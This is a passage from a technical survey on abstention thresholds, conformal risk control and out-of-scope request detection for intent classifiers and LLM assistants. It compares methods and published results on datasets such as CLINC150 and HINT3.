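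With those penalties, answering all 100 requests in the example gives a total of 240, refusing 30 gives 30 + 3 × 10 = 60, and refusing 50 gives 50. Refusing the extra 20 lowers the total because these are the least certain of the 70 remaining requests and contain all three errors, a rate of 15%, which is above the 10% limit. The selective risk at 70% coverage is only 4.3% because it averages over all 70 answers. If the penalty for an error were 5 instead of 10, the limit would be 20%. The system should then answer those 20 requests, since refusing 30 would give a total of 45 and refusing 50 would give 50.

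The rule needs the probability that the answer is right, and softmax doesn't supply it. For an out-of-scope request no label is right, so

P(correct) = P(in scope) × P(right label, given that the request is in scope)

Suppose an assistant should answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. If its classifier gives the top label 95%, but there is a 15% chance that the request is out of scope, the answer has only a 0.85 × 0.95 = about 81% chance of being right, so the assistant should abstain. A detection score can help estimate the chance that a request is in scope, but an energy or distance score must first be converted into a probability using labelled requests, including out-of-scope ones.

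Chow's model gives every abstention the same penalty, A, even though the assistant is supposed to decline unsupported requests. Suppose declining those requests had no penalty, and the only uncertainty were whether a request is in scope. If q is the probability that it is out of scope and E is the penalty for an error, the expected penalty is qE for answering and (1 − q)A for abstaining. When A is 1 and E is 10, the highest q at which the assistant should answer falls from 10% to 9.1%, which hardly matters. When A is 1 and E is 2, it falls from 50% to 33%, so the simplification is safe only when the penalty for errors is much larger than the penalty for abstentions.

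Costs can also vary between requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of abstaining as c(x), a function of the input. For the customer with a stolen card, a refusal might cost 4 and an error 10. The assistant should then act on any answer to that customer that is more than 60% likely to be right, but require 90% for questions about exchange rates.

Many teams can't quantify the harm of a refusal, or can't measure it in the same units as the harm of an error. Instead of weighing the two harms, a team can set a maximum selective risk and answer as many requests as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which answers requests whose chance of error is below some limit, refuses those above it, and chooses at random for requests exactly at the limit.

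Minimising cost and capping selective risk can lead to very different limits on the chance of error in a single answer. Suppose 60 requests each have a 2% chance of error, 20 have 8% and 20 have 40%. If a refusal costs 1 and an error costs 10, Chow's rule answers the first 80 and refuses the rest, for a selective risk of 3.5%. If a team instead maximises coverage at a selective risk of 5%, the optimal rule also answers about one in six of the hardest requests, picked at random. The average meets the target, but a few customers get answers with a 40% chance of being wrong. A target for the average is easier to agree on than a cost for each error, but it allows some answers that Chow's rule would refuse.

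### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

A team has to estimate selective risk from a sample of labelled requests. If it tries many thresholds and keeps one with a low estimated risk, that low estimate will be partly due to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk*, accounts for this. The team chooses a target risk r* and a small probability δ. The algorithm reports a bound on the selective risk, and the probability that the true risk exceeds this bound is less than δ.

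The algorithm sorts the m labelled examples by confidence and runs a binary search for the threshold, which takes about log₂ m steps. At each step it counts the n examples that the threshold accepts and the k errors among them. It then finds the error rate b that solves

Σ from j = 0 to k of C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ / number of steps

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. Any higher rate would make so few errors very unlikely, so b serves as an upper bound. If b is below the target, the search lowers the threshold to accept more examples. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Dividing δ by the number of steps corrects for checking several thresholds.

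The bound requires a fair amount of data. With 1,000 labelled requests, the search takes ten steps, so δ = 0.05 leaves 0.005 for each step. If a threshold accepts n requests without error, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.005, and b falls below 5% only when n is at least 104. A set of 100 labelled requests is therefore too small to certify a 5% error rate for a chatbot this way, however good its classifier is.

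Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on images with δ = 0.001, using the top softmax probability as confidence. They calibrated on half of each validation set and tested on the other half. In all of their tests, the measured error stayed below the bound. The coverage that remained depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Coverage at a 2% target | Coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 84.7% | 96.0% |
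| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, one guess | 25.9% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, five guesses | 59.4% | 88.5% |

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is useless, because a bad score reduces coverage rather than safety. On ImageNet, when the model made one guess per image and answered for 60% of the images, using softmax probability as the score gave an error rate of 10%, while using the disagreement between repeated dropout runs gave more than 20%.

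Every image in these tests belonged to one of the classes. For an assistant, the labelled sample has to include unsupported requests in the same proportion as customers send them. In the example of 100 requests, a sample of only supported requests would have shown one error in 68 answers, or 1.5%, when the true error rate was 4.3%.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different guarantee that takes less calculation. It applies to any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. With λ as the level of caution, the method picks the smallest λ for which

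(n / (n + 1)) × average loss on the n calibration examples + B / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. For abstention, a suitable loss equals 1 when the system answers wrongly and 0 when it answers correctly or abstains. With 999 labelled requests and α = 5%, the condition becomes (wrong answers + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.05, so the team picks the most lenient threshold that gives at most 49 wrong answers.

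The extra 1 stands for the next request, which the method counts as a certain failure. In the proof, a hypothetical team already knows the losses on all 1,000 requests and picks the most lenient threshold that keeps their average within 5%. The real threshold is at least as strict as the team's, so its loss can't be higher. If the new request is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, its expected loss under the team's threshold is the average over all 1,000, which is at most 5%. When no scores tie, the real threshold's expected loss is also at least α − 2B/(n + 1), or 4.8% here, so the method isn't overcautious either.

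The guarantee concerns an average over possible calibration samples as well as over requests. In a medical test with α = 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues defined the loss as the share of tumour tissue that an image model missed. They repeated the calibration on 1,000 random splits of the data, and the mean loss was 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normal, the loss exceeded 10% in about 45% of the splits. A team that calibrates only once may therefore prefer Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, which fails only with probability δ.

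The same formula tightens the earlier rule for setting a threshold from supported requests alone. If the loss is 1 when the system refuses a supported request, then with 100 held-out requests and α = 5%, the condition is (refusals + 1) / 101 ≤ 0.05. This allows four refusals instead of five and keeps the average false-refusal rate to at most 5%.

Selective risk is harder to use with the method because it is the ratio of wrong answers to all answers. If three of 70 answers are wrong, abstaining on a request that the assistant would have answered correctly leaves three errors in 69, so more caution can raise the error rate. The loss in the 999-request example avoids this problem by counting wrong answers as a share of all requests. But if the assistant answers only half of the requests, a 5% limit on that share still allows 10% of its answers to be wrong.

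A target of α for selective risk can be written as a limit on an average loss. Each wrong answer has a loss of 1 − α, each correct answer −α and each abstention 0, so the average is zero or less exactly when selective risk is at most α. But the loss rises from −α to 0 when a more cautious system abstains on a request it would have answered correctly, which breaks the condition that losses never rise with caution. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the maximum.

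Their repair replaces each request's loss with the highest loss it would have at any stricter threshold. Here that turns every −α into 0, so correct answers no longer offset errors, and the only threshold that qualifies is one where the model refuses everything. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a milder repair that averages the losses first, which lets correct answers still offset errors but omits the finite-sample correction. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, meaning roughly that one more example barely changes the chosen threshold. Using losses that never rise as the threshold gets stricter is one way to get stability, but other procedures may be stable without such losses.

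### When the mix of requests changes

Both guarantees assume that the labelled sample and the live requests come from the same source. Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee requires independent draws from one distribution. Conformal risk control makes the slightly weaker assumption that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration and test examples is equally likely. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying changes in data between training and use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways the same-source assumption fails in practice. The proportions of familiar kinds of input can change, or inputs can come from a domain absent from training.

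A change in the proportion of out-of-scope requests is enough to invalidate a guarantee. In the example at 70% coverage, the assistant answered two of 20 out-of-scope requests. If customers sent 80 out-of-scope requests for every 80 supported ones, it would answer eight of them at the same threshold. With the one error on supported requests, that makes nine errors in 76 answers, so selective risk would rise from 4.3% to 11.8% without any change in the classifier.

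Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured this effect on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. They calibrated thresholds for three language models with four to eight billion parameters, allowing 10% of answers to be wrong. The calibration questions were split equally among easy, medium and hard. When half the test questions were hard, the error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B, 32% for Llama-3.1-8B and 15% for Gemma-3-4B.

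The shift in the mix explains only part of that failure, because even without it the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method should have kept this to 5%. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration set of about 586 questions, which they say makes the bound loose, but a loose upper bound would produce fewer violations. Two other causes seem more likely. They chose among 100 candidate thresholds without the correction that Geifman and El-Yaniv apply, and they measured errors on a test half small enough for the result to fluctuate. They also credit their method to Angelopoulos and colleagues, whose guarantee covers the expected loss, not the probability of exceeding a limit.

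Separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions reduced the violations to zero for Qwen and Llama and to 11% for Gemma. This works because the error rate within each group stays the same when only the proportions of the groups change. An assistant could set separate thresholds for groups it can observe, such as customers who write by app or by website, but not for unsupported requests, since it doesn't know which requests those are.

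### Confidence on unfamiliar questions

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied question answering when some inputs come from a domain absent from training. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD, where the task is to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets with the same task but different material, such as news articles or trivia. All the questions were therefore in scope, but half were out of distribution.

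Refusing every unfamiliar question would have discarded many correct answers. The model answered 81% of SQuAD questions correctly, 40% to 48% in four of the other datasets, and 18% in the fifth. But a top probability of 0.6 corresponded to about 80% accuracy on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. If an error is four times as bad as an abstention, Chow's rule requires a 75% chance of being right. At that top probability, the system should therefore answer a SQuAD question and refuse one from another dataset, which no single threshold on the raw probability can achieve.

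Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a *calibrator*, a small separate model that predicts whether the main model's answer is right. It uses the main model's five highest probabilities, the length of the passage and the length of the answer. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets, never the one used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 pairings of training and test datasets.

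| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and another dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row follows from the model's accuracy. The model was right on about 60% of the mixed questions, so even with a perfect ranking, it can answer at most 0.60 / 0.80 = 75% of them at 80% accuracy. In general, coverage can't exceed accuracy divided by one minus the target risk. Low coverage may be due to this limit rather than a poor detector, so the limit is worth calculating first. In HINT3's gaming data, where 72% of messages are out of scope, no system can answer more than 28 / 0.95, or about 29%, of messages at 95% accuracy.

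At 80% accuracy, the calibrator closed about 30% of the gap between the raw probability and a perfect ranking, but at 90% it closed less than a fifth. Unfamiliar examples helped even though they came from a different dataset than the test. They were more useful for training the calibrator than for further training the main model, which reached 51.8% coverage with them. The reverse was true when the researchers had examples from the test dataset itself, so a team that can collect messages from its new source should use them to train the main model.

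Some of the improvement may not carry over to a chatbot. The calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7% without passage length as a feature. Passage length differs greatly between the datasets, so it probably helped the calibrator recognise which dataset a question came from, whereas short customer messages contain no such obvious clue.

A more serious limit for scope detection appeared when Kamath and colleagues tested on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. They treated every question below a confidence threshold as unanswerable. The calibrator scored 54.0% and the raw probability 53.1%, compared with 48.9% for always making the same choice. The unanswerable questions closely resemble the answerable ones, just as near out-of-scope requests resemble in-scope ones. A score that predicts errors on unfamiliar material can therefore be almost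 useless for requests that look familiar but have no right answer.

### When too little is worth answering

Abstention can only select from the answers a model already gets right. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) show when that is not enough in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*. They trained small models on 1,014 sentences from US financial filings to extract the names of people, organisations and places, then tested them on about 300 sentences each from filings, financial news and general-interest tweets. They counted a sentence as wrong if it contained any extraction error, and the system ranked sentences by its confidence in the least certain name it had extracted from each.

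On filings, the main model, a language model with half a billion parameters, got 34.3% of sentences wrong when it answered everything. Its error rate was below 2% on the 40% of sentences it was most confident about. That 40% is only about 120 sentences, so a rate below 2% means at most two errors. With two errors in 120, the bound in Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm puts the true error rate at up to about 5%, with 95% confidence, if the threshold was fixed in advance.

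On financial news, the error rate fell from 58.8% to 15–25%, but only at low coverage. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and selecting by confidence score never produced a usefully large group of correct ones. By the formula above, even with a perfect ranking, the model could have answered only about 5.6% of tweets at a 10% error rate.

The scores also became less reliable, for reasons that depended on the type of model. The BERT model's top probability separated right from wrong extractions with an AUROC of 0.922 on filings and 0.615 on tweets. The language model wrote its answers in JSON, which includes brackets and field names, and the probability of its whole output averaged above 0.9 on tweets even when the answer was wrong. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this predictable formatting masked uncertainty about the names. Measuring the probability of the names alone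 gave an AUROC of 0.721 on tweets, compared with 0.626 for the whole output. Asking the model five times and counting how often it gave the same name did not solve the problem, because it sometimes repeated the same mistake all five times.

The tweets were not about finance and also differed from the filings in style, date and how annotators had labelled them, so the experiment can't show which difference caused the errors. The models were also far smaller than most deployed language models. Still, when the error rate is 95%, someone should decide whether to use the model on that source at all before looking at its confidence in single answers. Zheng and colleagues recommend screening for severe shifts first, using confidence only within supported domains and sending everything else to a person, but they didn't build or test the screening step.

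### Moving a threshold to new questions

A threshold that no longer fits can also make a system refuse too often. Salem and colleagues calibrated thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam-style test with ten options per question, and applied them to ARC Challenge. Llama answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen and Gemma answered none. A threshold calibrated on one set of open-ended questions, NQ Open, also produced no answers on another, TriviaQA. A system that never answers can't exceed an error limit, so the violation rate alone would make these transfers look safe.

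New labelled examples solved the problem for Llama on ARC, but only when there were enough of them. With 25 ARC questions, no threshold qualified, because certifying a 10% error rate with 95% confidence requires at least 29 answers without a mistake. Coverage was 27.7% with 50 questions, 55.9% with 100 and 70.4% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro questions to those 500 lowered coverage to 41.7%. On TriviaQA, coverage was zero even with 500 new examples.

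A threshold can fail when the prompt changes, even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen on ARC with one prompt, then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. At the old threshold, 20.3% of its answers were wrong, twice the limit. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A prompt in formal academic language made almost no difference, with 7.8% of answers wrong. Because the effect of a rewording is hard to predict, a team that edits its prompt needs to recheck the threshold on labelled requests.

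## Asking a large language model whether a request fits, and how it compares with a small classifier

A large language model can judge whether a request is in scope without a detection score or a threshold. The developer lists the supported intents in the prompt and tells the model to reply "unknown" if none of them fits. Supporting a new intent takes one more line in the list and no retraining. The choice of model, the wording of the prompt and the length of the list affect how often the model misses an out-of-scope request or rejects a supported one.

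### What goes into the prompt

*Beyond the Known* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) uses a plain prompt that describes the task, lists the intents, specifies the format of the reply and ends with the customer's request. A second version adds up to five example requests after each intent. Wang and colleagues had to limit this version to 40 intents to fit the examples into the prompt.

In their 2024 comparison, Arora and colleagues choose new examples for every request. They convert all training queries into vectors in advance, and an LLM writes a description of each intent. When a request arrives, the system looks up the most similar training queries for each intent and drops any that are not similar enough. The prompt then contains the descriptions, the remaining examples and an instruction to reason before answering.

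The question can also take two forms, which Grote, Hariharan and Weinhardt compare in *Prompting for the Unknown* (2026). An implicit prompt asks which intent the request belongs to and allows "unknown" if the model is unsure. An explicit prompt asks only whether the request is an outlier, so choosing the intent takes a second prompt. They tested both forms, with and without examples of unsupported requests, on four open LLMs and three datasets with a fifth of the intents held out. The explicit prompt caught the most unsupported requests when it included no such examples. When it included them, it caught about as many as the implicit prompts. Requests rejected by the implicit prompts were more often actually unsupported than those rejected by the explicit prompts.

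Since the reply is a single choice, each prompt gives one recall and one false-refusal rate, with no threshold to adjust. The developer can change these rates only by rewording the prompt, which has effects that are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues tried five prompts on Llama 2 70B Chat. With the original prompt, the model caught 49.5% of out-of-scope requests. Asking for a reason before the answer lowered this to 42.0%, and changing the order of the prompt's parts lowered it to 33.4%. When asked to name new intents, the model caught only 28.4%, although its accuracy on supported requests rose from 56.8% to 63.3%.

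If rewording a prompt raises recall on out-of-scope requests, the model may only be refusing more of everything. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested three prompts on documents that belonged to none of 16 categories. The prompt with generic definitions of the categories gave the highest detection rate for all four models. The paper reports that it did not measure false rejections, so the definitions may not have helped the models distinguish these documents from ones that did fit a category.

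LLMs also sometimes reply with a label that isn't on the list. When Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT, it did this for about 8.5% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries. For example, it replied "math" to a question about how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100. Wang and colleagues count such replies as failures, whereas *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* counts them as rejections. Counting them as rejections makes more sense for a deployed assistant, because a program can check the reply against the list and decline the request if it finds no match. But the assistant would then wrongly refuse a supported request if the model reworded the label.

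### Claude Haiku against RoBERTa

Rodrigues and Vas published a direct comparison in August 2026. They gave Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 a list of CLINC150's 150 intents and allowed it to answer "oos" (out of scope), but gave it no examples. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on 15,250 labelled queries, including 250 out-of-scope ones with their own label. A third system used only counts of words and word pairs. The test had 4,500 supported queries and 1,000 out-of-scope ones.

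| System | In-scope accuracy | OOS recall | OOS F1 | Median time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no examples | 89.2% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 981 ms |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0% | 58.1% | 73.0% | 2.4 ms |
| Word counts | 90.7% | 36.4% | 51.7% | under 0.1 ms |

Claude missed about one in seven out-of-scope queries, while RoBERTa missed about two in five. Rodrigues and Vas conclude that an LLM is the better choice where handling out-of-scope requests is critical to safety.

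RoBERTa was about 400 times faster than Claude by median response time, though the paper describes the difference as three orders of magnitude. One Claude call in 20 took longer than 1.8 seconds, well above the half second the paper treats as acceptable in conversation. Claude cost $0.25 per 1,000 requests. The paper puts the marginal cost of the local classifiers at zero, which leaves out the cost of the computer they run on.

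The LLM's advantage is clearest when the list of intents changes. In the earlier test with two imaginary apps, RoBERTa scored 0% on the app it had not been trained for. Claude, given the relevant list of intents for each app, scored 94.3% and 93.9%. This would be useful to a company that sets up a different assistant for every client, since it may have no labelled queries for a new client.

The two-app test doesn't measure refusals, because the right intent was always on Claude's list. Small models can also do better than RoBERTa's 0% on a new list. A nearest-neighbour classifier can add an intent as soon as someone supplies a few examples. With five examples per intent, one such classifier scored 64.2% on the full CLINC150 test, which is harder because it has twice as many intents and includes the out-of-scope queries.

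On ATIS, a set of flight queries with plenty of training data, RoBERTa scored 95.9% and Claude 84.1%. Rodrigues and Vas attribute part of the gap to compound labels such as "flight+airfare", for which Claude often returned plausible combinations that weren't on the list of labels. Claude handled noisy speech transcripts better than the word-count system, scoring 92.5% against 80.0% in the worst noise, but that test had only 120 queries and did not include RoBERTa.

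### The same figures on live traffic

Rodrigues and Vas do not give false-refusal rates in their results, but recall and F1 together determine them. Everything in this calculation is arithmetic from their rounded figures. With recall R, precision is

P = F1 × R / (2R − F1)

which gives 84.4% for Claude and 98.2% for RoBERTa. The formula for precision given earlier then puts the false-refusal rate at about 3.5% for Claude and 0.24% for RoBERTa, or roughly 158 and 11 of the 4,500 supported queries. The remaining in-scope errors are wrong intents, at 7.3% for Claude and 3.8% for RoBERTa.

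Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them out of scope, and both systems keep the same rates.

| Outcome | Claude Haiku 4.5 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported requests caught, of 100 | 86 | 58 |
| Unsupported requests answered | 14 | 42 |
| Supported requests refused, of 9,900 | about 350 | about 24 |
| Supported requests given the wrong intent | about 720 | about 370 |

Claude catches 28 more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also refuses about 325 more supported requests and misreads about 350 more. Only one in five of Claude's refusals is correct, compared with seven in ten of RoBERTa's. A missed out-of-scope request would have to do far more harm than the other errors to justify choosing Claude for this traffic.

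The F1 ranking would also reverse if 1% of requests were out of scope, with Claude at about 32% and RoBERTa at about 64%. Their F1 scores would be equal if about 6% of requests were out of scope.

The overall accuracy of Claude and RoBERTa on CLINC150 depends just as much on the share of out-of-scope queries. With 18.2% of the test queries out of scope, Rodrigues and Vas report 88.5% for Claude and 89.1% for RoBERTa, which they call a statistical tie. With 1% out of scope, Claude would score 89.2% and RoBERTa 95.6%. With half out of scope, which is closer to the share for the mattress shop and the supplement seller in HINT3, Claude would be clearly better, at 87.4% to RoBERTa's 77.1%. An operator therefore needs at least a rough estimate of its own out-of-scope share before choosing between them.

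### How much of the gap is due to the baseline

Claude refused about 15 times as many supported queries as RoBERTa, so their recall figures are not directly comparable. A fairer comparison would adjust RoBERTa to refuse more often, until its false-refusal rate matched Claude's 3.5%, and then compare recall. Rodrigues and Vas used the extra label without this adjustment.

RoBERTa's strictness probably comes from its training data, where one query in 61 was out of scope, compared with one in 5.5 in the test. For this test, the correction for label frequencies described earlier would multiply the odds of the "none of these" label by about 13, which would raise both recall and false refusals. For live traffic with 1% out of scope, the training mix was already about right.

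Earlier results suggest that small models can catch many more out-of-scope requests than they did in this comparison. With thresholds that refused 5% of CLINC150's supported queries, the RoBERTa classifier of Podolskiy and colleagues caught 92.7% of the out-of-scope ones using the Mahalanobis distance, without any out-of-scope training examples. BERT-base, an older model, caught 87.5% with the same method. Both figures are above Claude's 85.6%, though at a somewhat higher false-refusal rate. A better detection score and a threshold that allows more false refusals could close most of the 27-point gap in recall. The two studies trained their classifiers separately, so measuring how much of the gap would remain requires a new experiment.

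Claude may also have scored higher because its training data included the test queries. CLINC150 and its labels have been public since 2019, so they could be in the web text used to train an LLM. Grote and colleagues raise this concern about their own LLMs and datasets. Rodrigues and Vas could have tested for it with newly written queries, but they used only the public ones.

They tested one LLM, and the choice of model matters a great deal. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely available models of up to nine billion parameters, giving each a list of intents and no examples. The models averaged 46.8% accuracy on 500 CLINC150 queries, and none reached 80% on BANKING77. The study did not measure out-of-scope detection, and its scoring counted a correct answer as wrong if the wording didn't match. Still,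 a team that runs a small open model on its own hardware can't assume the model will do as well as Claude.

### What the models of 2023 and 2024 could do

Older evidence was much less favourable to LLMs. Wang and colleagues compared a March 2023 version of ChatGPT with classifiers fine-tuned on the full training data. They held out some intents as out of scope, so many of the unsupported requests were similar to supported ones. UniNL, one of the strongest classifiers, scores a request by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data.

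| Dataset | Intents supported | ChatGPT, OOS recall | UniNL, OOS recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING77 | 25% | 39.1% | 93.0% |
| BANKING77 | 50% | 22.2% | 78.2% |
| BANKING77 | 75% | 15.6% | 85.7% |
| CLINC150 | 25% | 58.2% | 77.3% |
| CLINC150 | 50% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| CLINC150 | 75% | 33.2% | 84.0% |

With three quarters of the banking intents supported, ChatGPT accepted more than 80% of out-of-scope requests. For example, when a customer asked whether a top-up had been cancelled, it chose the intent for charges on top-ups by bank transfer. GPT-4 was hardly better at refusing. In a test with 20 supported intents, it caught 49.5% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 48.5% for ChatGPT, though it classified 87.5% of supported requests correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 74.8%.

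Adding examples helped ChatGPT recognise supported requests more than unsupported ones. With 40 intents, going from no examples to five per intent raised in-scope accuracy from 67.3% to 86.8%. The share of unsupported requests it detected rose from 31.9% to 45.6% with one example per intent, then fell to 32.8% with five. With five intents and five examples of each, ChatGPT detected 88.9% of unsupported requests, close to UniNL's 90.9%, and its overall accuracy was slightly higher than UniNL's.

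These models are now several generations old, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much better on one test, reaching 85.6%. But that test used CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, which are mostly easier than held-out banking intents, so comparing the two studies doesn't show how much LLMs have improved since 2023. Rodrigues and Vas also have no result for near requests.

Arora and colleagues tested seven LLMs on the three HINT3 chatbots and three in-house shopping datasets. Mistral Large had the highest average OOS recall, at 0.641, compared with 0.489 for SetFit with negative augmentation, the small model trained partly on damaged sentences. The weakest LLM reached only 0.246, so the gap between the best and worst LLMs was larger than the best one's lead over the small model. Claude 3 Haiku had a recall of 0.601, while Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model, had 0.458.

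On the gaming chatbot, SetFit with negative augmentation caught 66.5% of out-of-scope requests, more than any of the LLMs. On OADP, it caught none and Claude 3 Haiku caught only 3.6%. The false-refusal rates behind these recall figures may differ, but Claude 3 Haiku had a higher average F1 than SetFit (0.736 against 0.658), though it took about 56 times as long per request.

Arora and colleagues may have put the LLMs at a disadvantage by replacing intent names with random numbers and supplying descriptions, which they did to stop the LLMs from relying on the names. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) tested a similar change on Qwen2.5-7B, an open LLM. Replacing names with neutral codes while keeping the same descriptions lowered its detection of missing answers by 20 points on news topics and 31 points on encyclopedia categories.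 Each estimate comes from 20 texts or fewer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Why longer lists and broader intents cause trouble

ChatGPT's recall in the table above falls as the share of supported intents rises, while UniNL's shows no steady decline. Comparing F1 would have hidden this difference, because Xu and colleagues report that out-of-scope F1 falls for every small-model method they tested as more intents are supported. They attribute the fall to growing overlap in meaning, but holding out fewer intents also leaves fewer out-of-scope requests in the test, which by itself lowers F1. Recall doesn't depend on the share of test requests that are out of scope, so ChatGPT's decline needs another explanation.

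Arora and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with requests they wrote for 20 narrow shopping intents, ten about recommending products and ten about evaluating them. For example, "Show laptops under 50k" belongs to the budget-based recommendation intent. They then made broader intents by merging up to five narrow ones at random from the same group, and gave the models between one and five of these intents at a time. They repeated each setting with ten random selections.

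The LLMs got worse at detecting out-of-scope requests as the intents became broader and more numerous, and they declined much more than SetFit with negative augmentation did. The breadth of the intents hardly affected the LLMs' accuracy on supported requests. Arora and colleagues recommend using a short list of narrow intents when an LLM needs to refuse out-of-scope requests well.

A likely reason is that an LLM judges a request by what an intent seems to mean. If an intent covers recommendations by budget, customer rating and current offers, a request for a recommendation by delivery date seems to fit too. It is out of scope only because the developer chose to exclude it, and a few examples don't make that choice clear. A small classifier has less general knowledge to use in guessing what else the intent covers.

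Part of the difference may come from the measurement. For SetFit, Arora and colleagues computed AUROC from a continuous score. An LLM gives only a yes or no, which they treated as a score of 1 or 0, and AUROC then reduces to

(1 + OOS recall − false-refusal rate) / 2

This value changes whenever the LLM refuses more or less often, even if it ranks requests as well as before. SetFit's AUROC would not change with such a shift. The LLMs' steeper fall may therefore be partly a shift towards accepting requests, which a different prompt might reverse. Lists of one to five intents are also far shorter than those of most assistants.

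The October 2026 benchmark that tested Qwen with neutral codes shows such a shift on CLINC150. A keyword search picked the most likely intents for each query, and Qwen chose one of them or "none". When the list grew from two intents to ten, the share of out-of-scope queries that Qwen refused fell from 85% to 63%. Among supported queries whose intent was on the list, the share it wrongly refused also fell, from 6.3% to 2.4%.

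A two-intent list is still a poor choice, because the search left out the right intent for 31 of the 300 supported queries. With those queries included, Qwen refused about 13% of supported queries with two intents and 3.3% with ten. Laya, a model built to choose among options supplied with each request, reacted in the opposite way to a longer list. It caught 83% of out-of-scope queries with two intents and 99% with ten, but its false refusals rose from 15.2% to 48.8%.

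In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) used a small BERT classifier to shorten the list of intents given to an LLM. The classifier passed its uncertain cases to the LLM with only the intents it ranked most probable. One test used conversations between visitors and a robot receptionist in a hospital, with eight supported intents. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 133 supported and 27 unsupported utterances, so the counts behind them can be recovered.

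Shortening the list raised the number of out-of-scope utterances caught by the combination of BERT and the LLM Mixtral from two to 15 of the 27, but it also raised the number of supported utterances wrongly refused from one to 32. Correct answers to supported utterances fell only from 97 to 96, so most of the new refusals replaced wrong answers. That is an improvement if a visitor can simply ask again. On the other corpus, which contains dialogue from television shows and has 30 intents, shortening the list hardly changed detection.

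### Choosing the intent first and checking it afterwards

If a long list makes "none" hard to choose, the system can take that option away and decide about scope separately. Arora and colleagues do this in two steps:

1. The prompt lists only the supported intents, and the LLM has to choose one.
2. The system takes the vector that the LLM computes internally for the last token of the prompt. It compares this vector with the stored vectors of the chosen intent's training queries and refuses the request if the average similarity is too low.

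The second step doesn't involve the other intents, and it restores the adjustable threshold that a plain prompt lacks. It takes about 300 milliseconds because the LLM processes the prompt without generating any text. Arora and colleagues tested the method with Mistral-7B on the HINT3 chatbots.

| Chatbot | In-scope accuracy, prompt only | In-scope accuracy, two steps | OOS recall, prompt only | OOS recall, two steps |
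|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 84.2% | 76.7% | 46.5% | 71.5% |
| Curekart | 86.3% | 73.6% | 37.6% | 78.2% |
| Powerplay11 | 68.9% | 41.1% | 20.5% | 95.0% |

Overall accuracy rose on all three, with the largest rise on the gaming chatbot, from 35.7% to 78.0%. But these test sets contain many unsupported messages. Based on the figures in the table, the two-step method improves accuracy only if at least 23% of messages are out of scope for the mattress shop, 24% for the supplement seller and 27% for the gaming company. Below those levels, it loses more accuracy on supported requests than it gains on unsupported ones. Arora and colleagues note that a team can cap this loss by choosing a different threshold, though this lowers recall somewhat.

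The method also requires access to the model's internal vectors, which companies that sell LLMs through an interface usually don't provide. Arora and colleagues chose Mistral-7B because its weights are public. Mistral-7B had one of the lowest recalls of their seven LLMs, so a stronger model might gain less from the method.

### Later comparisons

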